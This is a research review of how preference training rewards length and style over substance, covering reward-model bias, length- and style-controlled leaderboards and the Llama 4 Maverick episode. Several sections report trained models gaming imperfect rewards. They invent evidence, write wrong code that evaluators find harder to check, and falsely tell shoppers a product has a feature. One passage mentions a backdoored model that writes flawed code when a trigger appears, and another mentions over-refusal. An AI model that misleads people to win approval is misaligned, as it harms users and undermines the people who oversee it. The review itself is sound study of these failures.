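Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward a model gains in training comes from longer answers. They applied PPO to SFT models built on Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, using three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes in each pair counts as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies and no human judgments. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the rejected one came from a prompt that asked for something worse, such as an unhelpful reply.

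The researchers sorted the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide. Within each band, they compared the average reward of the PPO model's answers with that of the SFT model's answers. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If PPO had only moved answers into longer bands, this average would be zero.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
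| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rise in average reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2 per cent figure for WebGPT is based on few answers, because the SFT model rarely wrote answers as long as the PPO model's. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the PPO model's answers averaged only 120 tokens, so more of them fell into the same length bands as the SFT model's. In that run, 15 per cent of the gain was unrelated to length. The share is therefore uncertain, but length accounted for most of the gain in both runs. On Stack, the SFT model's answers were already close to the maximum length, which left PPO less room to lengthen them.

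These figures break down the reward score, not the quality of the answers. If a longer answer is better because it explains more, a comparison within length bands attributes that improvement to length.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly the target length, which they set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also tried sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest, which requires no further training. A panel of AI judges, designed to imitate human preferences, then compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the SFT model. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

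| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets, so a developer looking only at win rates couldn't have distinguished a model trained on preferences from one trained to reach a target length.

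Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences, though. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest SFT answers were longer than those from the length-trained model but won less often, so training for length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, which the SFT model would rarely write, so the trained model has to add description instead. Without the penalty, answers on those two datasets got longer and won fewer comparisons, which fits this explanation.

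The models were small, and the judges were OpenAI models that may themselves favour longer responses. A 13-billion-parameter reward model made only slightly better predictions, but it is still small by current standards. Developers now also combine several kinds of reward, so the percentages describe the models of 2023.

PPO itself does not always lengthen answers. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons tended to score longer answers lower, and PPO with that reward model did not lengthen them. Refusals are short and usually harmless. On the three helpfulness datasets, by contrast, DPO also lengthened answers, raising the WebGPT average from 100 to 164 tokens.

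### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only 55.7 per cent of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Training had turned a slight preference for longer answers in the data into the main influence on the model's scores.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair. Its confidence stayed low for most pairs. In most of the pairs it learned to predict confidently, the longer answer was preferred, and in most of the pairs it confidently got wrong, the shorter answer was preferred. Length is a simple pattern in noisy data, so the reward model can learn it long before it learns anything about accuracy or relevance.

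The researchers tried to correct for length by balancing the data, discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, this cut the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Always picking the longer answer would have done better. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent, so that reward model had learned a good deal besides length. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

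The WebGPT result suggests that its reward model had learned little apart from length, though the drop in accuracy probably overstates this. If the preferred answer in the test pairs tended to be the longer one, as it did in the dataset, any model that ignored length would lose some accuracy.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Evaluators can also correct the win rate for length without changing the training data. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, the benchmark that several of the training comparisons used. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

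They fitted a regression that divides the log-odds of winning into three parts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × L + instruction term

The model term represents how good the model is overall, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. L measures how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. The researchers divided the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences and passed the result through the tanh function, which levels off so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. After fitting the regression, the researchers set L to zero and calculated the resulting win rate.

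A hypothetical model wins 50 per cent of comparisons when its answer is as long as the baseline's, and 69 per cent when its answer is 1.1 standard deviations longer, which makes L equal to 0.8. If we ignore the instruction term, the regression gives a model term of 0 and a φ of 1, because log-odds of 0.8 correspond to a 69 per cent chance of winning. If four fifths of the model's answers are longer by this amount, its raw win rate is 65 per cent, but its length-controlled win rate is 50 per cent.

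That correction is right if the judge just likes long answers. But the model might write longer answers on subjects it knows well, and those answers might win because they are better. The data would look the same in both cases, so the regression would still give a controlled win rate of 50 per cent.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a reliable estimate also requires both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If the invented model had written only long answers, the data wouldn't show how it performs at equal length, so the estimate would be an extrapolation.

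Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Before correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 per cent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when it was told to be detailed. After correction, the rates were 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

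The correction also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were fairly short, went from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and rose 20 places. Preference-trained open models fell the most. One Mistral model, trained with DPO and helped by best-of-16 selection, dropped from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent. Dubois and colleagues say this pattern fits the idea that open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

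A corrected score can be gamed too. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. A naive regression attributed the model's low score entirely to brevity and raised it from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. A safeguard that limits the size of φ, the length coefficient, reduced this to 12.2 per cent.

Across 38 models, controlling for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena's ranking also measures approval, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that its users may attend more to surface features than to factual accuracy. The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had given length more weight than human voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking measures quality more accurately.

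### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Arena's votes have the same problem. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group that created Arena, introduced a correction for four features: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Arena normally estimates each model's strength with the Bradley-Terry formula. The correction, called style control, adds a term for each feature so that the regression can attribute some wins to style rather than to the model.

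Each term uses the relative difference between the answers, (A − B) / (A + B), which is then standardised. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (a relative difference of 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (0.02).

In LMSYS's regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56 per cent of the time. That advantage equals 43 rating points, about half the gap between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were much smaller, between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

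The table shows how the corrections affected some models' ranks. Models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Length control | Formatting control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
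| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini had ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they lost much of that standing once the rankings were corrected for response length and formatting. ChatGPT-4o stayed first under every correction, so these features don't explain its lead.

Style may not be the only reason GPT-4o-mini did so well. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Because refusals are short, a regression that controls for length may attribute some losses to length when users meant to penalize the lack of an answer.

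LMSYS gives another example of a hidden common cause. A model that writes out its reasoning produces a longer answer and is also more likely to be right. The group said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the effect of length from the effect of the extra content.

The same method can correct for other influences on a vote. Since May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the regression has also adjusted for two biases in votes collected partway through ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the leaderboard, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view.

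### Emoji, tone and Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, extended style control to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* An AI model sorted answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65 per cent of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

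When the regression included all the features, length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and −0.004 for emoji, so emoji made practically no difference once tone and length were accounted for. These are associations, and better answers may also tend to be more cheerful.

The best-known case of a model tailored to Arena's voters also occurred that month. Willison quotes Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, which advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta released a different model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style they had seen on the leaderboard.

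LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

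The 30-place gap shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for votes, but not how much of that gain came from style. Meta's tuning may also have made the experimental version better at conversation in other ways. LMArena reports that this version dropped in the ranking after correction for style and sentiment, so style accounted for at least part of its position. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

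Formatting preferences matter beyond the leaderboard because developers also train reward models on Arena votes. A bulleted list is as easy to detect as a long answer, so a reward model could exaggerate voters' slight liking for lists, as Singhal and colleagues' models did with length, though they did not test lists. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena itself launched AutoEvals in July 2026, which rank models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences. These scores predict approval, and any stylistic bias the reward models have learned will affect them.

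### Removing length bias from training

Correcting a leaderboard doesn't change how the model behaves. To stop a model from writing needlessly long answers, developers have to change the preference data, the reward or the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues tried seven such changes and had the AI judges compare several of the resulting models with a model trained with ordinary PPO. A win rate of 50 per cent means that the judges preferred each model equally often.

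| Repair | Dataset | Length under ordinary PPO | Length after repair | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise the rewards during training | WebGPT | 230 | 128 | 49% |
| Add mismatched answers to the preference data | WebGPT | 230 | 139 | 49% |
| Subtract a penalty for length | RLCD | 94 | 72 | 44% |
| Balance the preference data by length | RLCD | 94 | 82 | 44% |
| Balance the preference data by length | Stack | 257 | 148 | 57% |

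On WebGPT, two fixes removed most of the extra length with hardly any loss of approval. One added training pairs in which an answer to the question is preferred to a good answer to a different question, which teaches the reward model to take relevance into account. On RLCD, both fixes in the table lost to ordinary PPO, but by less than the SFT model, which won only 37 per cent of its comparisons with PPO.

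The Stack result is the most encouraging. After training on balanced data, the model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model (148 tokens against 203), and the judges still preferred them to the 257-token answers from ordinary PPO. Any preference the judges had for longer answers cannot explain this result, so preference training can produce gains that don't depend on length, at least where the data contain other clear signals of what people value.

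None of the fixes worked in every setting. Penalising length stopped the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack, possibly because the reward model measured little besides length.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) try to separate length from the rest of the reward while the reward model is learning. They train two models together and combine their scores to predict each preference. The main model has 7 billion parameters, while the other has only 560 million and learns faster. They add random noise to the small model's input so that it can hardly use the meaning but can still pick up crude patterns such as length. Because the small model already accounts for the preferences that length explains, the main model should learn less from them. They then discard the small model, run PPO with the main one alone, and report better performance regardless of answer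 length.

Dubois and colleagues describe a related approach in which a reward model predicts both the length and the quality of an answer, and training makes the two predictions less correlated. Researchers have extended the idea to DPO.

Like style control for a leaderboard, these methods estimate how much length contributes to a preference and remove it, but they do so during training. They share the same weakness. If long answers in the data won because they explained more, the small model may also learn some of the preference for explanation, and the main model will then undervalue it. Nothing guarantees that the small model will learn only length.

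### Whether quality gains survive

Some of the gains from preference training cannot be due to a judge's liking for length, because they were measured without a judge. A maths problem has the same correct answer however long the solution is. OLMo 3's Instruct model got much better at competition mathematics after DPO, even though its chat data limited the length of preferred answers. That limit lowered its mathematics scores, so some of the extra length was probably useful working. But OLMo 3's preference data recorded no human choices, so the result is better evidence about DPO than about human approval.

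Recent work gives more reason to doubt gains that are measured only by an AI judge's preferences. In 2025, *Style Outweighs Substance* compared AI judges' preferences with a large set of more concrete measures of alignment and found that the two did not correlate. The redundant answers that won in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* add to this doubt, and in the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation.

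Style control also doesn't adjust for factual errors, since two answers can have the same number of words, lists and headers while one of them is false. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes an optional ranking, added that year, that combines votes with the correctness of each answer's claims. A claim counts as true if credible online sources support it. Under this ranking, most OpenAI models did better, while Anthropic's models did the same or worse. People generally preferred Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. Among Google's models, the older Gemini 2.5 series remained the most factual. The models differ in far more than preference training, so the comparison doesn't show what caused these differences, but it does show that the most popular model isn't necessarily the most accurate.

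### When longer answers are better

Singhal and colleagues' examples include a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but its answer ran to more than a hundred words and included the false claim that a magnetic force between the two metals would drive them apart. The magnet attracts the iron and leaves the aluminium behind. A rater would be right to prefer the longer answer, even though a student could learn something false from its explanation.

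There is evidence that voters reward information and not just length. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) analyzed about 7,000 votes on AI models that search the web, using software to break answers into individual facts. Answers that included more of the important facts were more likely to win. Longer answers have room for more facts, so a regression that removes the whole effect of length may also remove some of the effect of including more facts. On this view, length is often a sign of quality, and the length-controlled win rate underestimates how much a model has improved.

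The opposing argument is that voters notice the benefits of length more readily than its drawbacks. Each added claim could be wrong. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is entirely correct 60 per cent of the time, and one with twenty only 36 per cent. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed many false claims even when they were looking for them, so raters will often reward the extra detail without penalising the errors in it.

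Longer answers also take more time to read. The extra 130 tokens in the WebGPT answers come to about 100 words, or less than half a minute of reading. That matters little to someone who wants an explanation, but a lot to someone who needed a single fact and has to find it in the fourth sentence. Length control removes the reward for writing more but doesn't subtract anything for the reader's time, so when the extra words are useless to the reader, even the controlled win rate is too high.

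Which argument is stronger depends on the request. Worked steps help with a mathematics problem, and full coverage helps with a research question, but both get in the way when someone asks for a date or a yes or no. A reward model that has learned to favour length in general will favour longer answers to all of these requests.

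## Experiments that measure approval and correctness together

A length-controlled win rate still measures only what a judge preferred. In a more direct test, researchers show people answers that they already know to be right or wrong, from a model before and after preference training, and count how often people accept the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, with 150 hours of human evaluation, and found that training made wrong answers more convincing without making more answers right. A later team found serious faults in part of the set-up, and those faults change what the experiment can show.

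### A reading task and a programming task

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had four options, and three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct one. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct option and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems that the model solves by writing a Python program.

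The researchers started with two small models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Llama 2 7B on 531 example arguments for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder 7B on 2,148 solutions for the programming task. They then applied PPO with three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, a "task-specific" one trained on people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments, and a "general" one trained on about 39,000 Arena votes. The third, for the programming task, rewarded passing the two simplest tests as a proxy for human approval.

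The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, hired through the freelance site Upwork. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. The ten programming evaluators were students experienced in Python. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. After a trial round, the researchers dropped people who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written an answer. A verdict counted as approval if the evaluator was more than 50 per cent confident that the answer was right.

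| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three comparisons. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, so the increase does not come from the trained model failing on different questions.

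With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose much more than their approval rate. If they had only accepted more wrong answers, the two rates would have risen by the same amount, so they must also have rejected more right ones. Their final error rate was 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. Since about half of the model's answers were right, the evaluators must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones. By the covariance result, further training on such approvals would lower correctness.

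The two reading comparisons began with the same SFT model, but its false positive rate was 41.0 per cent in one and 46.7 per cent in the other. They used different samples of questions, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance. After training, the rate rose by much more than that, by 18 to 24 points.

Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the comparison, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The increase in errors was statistically significant in all three comparisons, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators. Evaluators also worked at least as hard on the trained model. In the reading task they used their full three minutes on both models, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

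As a control, Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect rewards with true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only a little or fell. The false positive rate increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make wrong answers this convincing only when the reward is an imperfect measure of correctness.

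### How wrong answers became more convincing

The researchers used the evaluators' explanations of their verdicts to work out what had misled them. On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after training. The invented evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical before training, and some of it supported the other option, but after training it fitted the argument. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained model backed the wrong option with economic studies and figures in billions of dollars, all presented as quotations, and the evaluator agreed, citing the statistics.

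Some of the trained model's misleading evidence consisted of real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its choice, so an evaluator who looked them up would have found them. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained model argued more consistently for one option, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

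In programming, evaluators wrote three to five tests for a program. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test, while the trained model's could pass them all. For one problem, an evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 per cent of the full APPS test suite, and rejected the starting model's program, which passed 58.3 per cent. The accepted program used nested loops and no helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), so the evaluator could not easily follow its logic and relied on tests. Across the sample, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, more complicated control flow and fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

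The results can be explained without any intent to deceive, although the word "mislead" in the paper's title can suggest it. Training on two simple tests leaves the errors that simple tests miss, and the evaluators' own tests were also simple, so they could miss the same errors.

Another test in the paper fits this reading. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed code whenever a hidden trigger appeared, and had detected the flawed programs almost perfectly with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, it did little better than chance. They conclude that detectors developed on deliberately corrupted models may not work on faults that arise by accident. Another possible explanation is that nothing in the model's internal activity indicated that its programs were wrong.

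### Faults in the reading experiment

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining its code. Using the original code, they reproduced the pattern on the reading task, where reward rose during training and correctness fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98 per cent of questions. Training had started from an SFT model released by Wen and colleagues, which already answered "B" 88.5 per cent of the time.

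A possible reason was in the code, which cut every story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, even though Llama 2 can read up to 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained the information needed to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. On most questions, then, the assistant could only guess an answer and write an argument for it.

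The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, without the story. A reward model can learn from these which arguments sound right, but it cannot check a quotation or find out what happened in the story. The scores could therefore hardly have tracked correctness, and in that case the covariance result predicts what Wen and colleagues found, that reward rose while correctness stayed roughly the same.

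Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither limitation. A table in its appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the assistant's inputs, even though the assistant saw the beginning of it. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the table what each model had read.

The evaluators, by contrast, had the full passage. They could not read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, but they had time to search for a quotation. They therefore had more information than either the assistant or its reward model had received in training, and the trained model still misled them more often.

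### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment and trained a new model. They gave the full story to both the assistant and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can process much longer texts. They also had the assistant reason before choosing an option, rather than choose first and argue afterwards as in the original. In a new prompt, they told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and described a system that marks which of the assistant's quotations match the story word for word.

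| Set-up | What the assistant read | What the reward model read | Correctness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 7B | First 482 tokens | No story | About 52% → about 50% |
| Repaired, Llama 3.1 8B | Full story | Full story | 49% → 72% |
| New model and prompts, old faults restored | Shortened story | No story | Stayed near chance |

In the repaired version, correctness rose together with the reward, the opposite of the original pattern. The gain was large for a model that began at chance on a two-option test. Part of it may have come from learning the new format rather than from better reading, since early in training the model often ran out of space before stating an answer.

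The run in the last row was meant to separate the effect of the full story from that of the newer model and prompts. Without the full story, the model learned little, so the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original decline in correctness did not return, so changing the model and prompts was enough to remove it, even with both faults in place. This doesn't fit the critics' own statement that the two faults were entirely responsible for the decline. Chandna and colleagues did not test whether the model or the prompts removed it. Either way, a small decline that disappears after such changes is weak evidence about RLHF in general.

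The rerun also covered only one of the three comparisons, the reading task with the general reward model. Chandna and colleagues write that each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and that their academic budget did not cover more. They had no human evaluators, so they measured correctness and reward but not approval. In the run with the old faults restored, the model's arguments may still have become more convincing while its answers stayed near chance. This is what Wen and colleagues mean by misleading people, and only a human study could have detected it.

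The repaired reward model's task was also easier than that of most raters. It received the whole story, an instruction to judge correctness and some help checking quotations. Its success supports the claim that RLHF improves correctness when the judge can recognise a right answer. This is compatible with the original paper's warning about judges who cannot recognise one.

### The original team's reply

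The two teams discussed the faults but disagreed about what they meant. The original researchers replied that they had designed the reward models with these flaws to simulate poor supervision and see how it affected people's judgments. They had left the article out of the reward model's input because human raters with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer. They stood by the description "unintended" because they had never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly. They defended the shortened stories by pointing out that common training software cuts long inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

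The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the assistant. Raters who don't open the article are a common problem in preference training, but if the assistant hasn't read the article it is answering questions about, a developer would normally want to fix that before training. The comparison with hurried raters is also imperfect. Chandna and colleagues note that in the earlier study behind this design, judges who could not see the story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second debater arguing the other side.

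The researchers also claimed more in the published paper than they defend in their reply. In the paper, they wrote that misleading behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and they criticised earlier studies for using unusual set-ups. In the reply, they describe their work as a "model organism", meaning a model built with a known weakness to study the consequences. That description suits the reading experiment better.

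### What remains of each task

On the reading task, human evaluators who were paid for accuracy and had the passage in front of them accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before, and nobody has offered evidence that this measurement is mistaken. It shows that a model can learn to write more persuasive arguments from a reward computed without access to the facts, and that these arguments are also more persuasive to people who have that access. It doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect when the assistant and its judge have the relevant information.

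The finding that correctness did not improve is much weaker, because with the story missing, neither the assistant nor the reward model had much to learn from. The control that rewarded true correctness did raise the score, so some improvement was possible, but only a little if that control used the same shortened stories.

The challenge weakens the programming result less. Chandna and colleagues found that the code also shortened the problem descriptions, to 384 tokens, but this affected only about 30 to 35 per cent of them. The reward also partly reflected correctness, because a correct program always passes the two simplest tests and many wrong ones fail. They did not expect the faults to explain most of the effect in this task.

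The assistant could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged compact programs without helper functions. Part of the loss of readability could come from this limit rather than from the approval-like reward. The training also used no human preferences, so the experiment is closer to a study of weak automatic tests than of RLHF as developers practise it. Nobody has yet rerun the programming task with full descriptions and a higher length limit.

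### A shop in which the outcome arrives later

In Wen and colleagues' tasks, an answer is right or wrong as soon as the model gives it, but much advice can only be judged by what happens when someone follows it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of advice with a simulated online shop in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

A customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and needs one particular feature. The shop's chatbot can see a table of each product's features, but the customer cannot and has to ask. Some entries are marked as unspecified, and the honest reply to a question about one of these is that the chatbot doesn't know. After the conversation, the customer buys one product or leaves.

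The researchers score the outcome as "true utility". Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

They then trained the chatbot with two kinds of feedback. Under immediate feedback, a simulated customer talked to two chatbots and said which service was more satisfying before learning anything about the product. Under partial hindsight, the customer learned whether the purchase had the required feature before choosing. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer throughout, so the training used no human preferences. In a separate check, its choice between two shops matched the majority choice of 30 people in all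 ten scenarios, though this is a small sample.

The table shows results for chatbots built on Llama 2 7B, as judged by simulated customers. Both measures range from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

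PPO with immediate feedback produced almost perfect satisfaction, but average utility was −0.71. At least 71 per cent of these customers must therefore have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, since only such purchases score below zero. Liang and colleagues found that satisfaction rose during training as utility fell. They found the same divergence with Llama 3 8B, and in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

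In one conversation, a customer needed an 8K television, and the cheapest model, at $1,010, had no resolution listed. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that model was 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 set.

### Why hindsight changes the incentive

A customer who rates a conversation immediately is rating it on what she expects to receive. If the chatbot tells her the television is 8K, she expects an 8K television and is satisfied, even if the claim is false. If she rates the conversation after delivery, a false claim still affects what she buys, but it doesn't change whether the television she receives is 8K.

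Real outcomes are slow to collect, and letting people suffer bad ones to produce training data could be unethical. RLHS therefore has a language model simulate the outcome. The simulation can be inaccurate, but the chatbot's claims to the customer do not influence it, so the chatbot gains nothing by making more favorable claims. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small model underlying the chatbot, PPO still reached a positive utility of 0.12.

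Liang and colleagues also give a bound on how much a longer view helps. Suppose that someone's total utility is the sum of a reward at every future step, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. An evaluator who has seen N steps of the outcome can then misjudge the difference between two chatbots by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

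With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 when N is 0 and about 0.05 when N is 50. The bound covers only the future that the evaluator hasn't seen. It assumes that what she has seen is accurate, so it does not measure the harm from a poor simulation.

### Satisfaction and regret among real shoppers

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. Each person used one of the two chatbots in one of ten shopping scenarios. They chose questions from a short menu, read the chatbot's pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

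| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got similar first ratings, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed that one left its users worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing, while the other helped its users. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation between a person's first rating and the utility that person received. They did find a significant correlation for the other chatbot, so immediate ratings were a better guide to quality when the chatbot was more honest.

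The 200 people also gave lower ratings than the simulated customers. Their rating of 3.74 out of 5 corresponds to 0.37 on the scale from −1 to 1, far below the 0.95 that simulated customers gave after DPO on immediate feedback. The 0.95 rating is for Llama 2, so the comparison is rough, but training against a simulated customer may have exaggerated how much satisfaction could improve.

The human study did not include the chatbot from before preference training, so it shows only that feedback after the outcome produced a better chatbot than immediate feedback did. The evidence that immediate feedback made the chatbot worse than it had been before training comes from the simulations. The purchases were also imaginary and took about five minutes. People spending their own money might ask more questions or check the product page.

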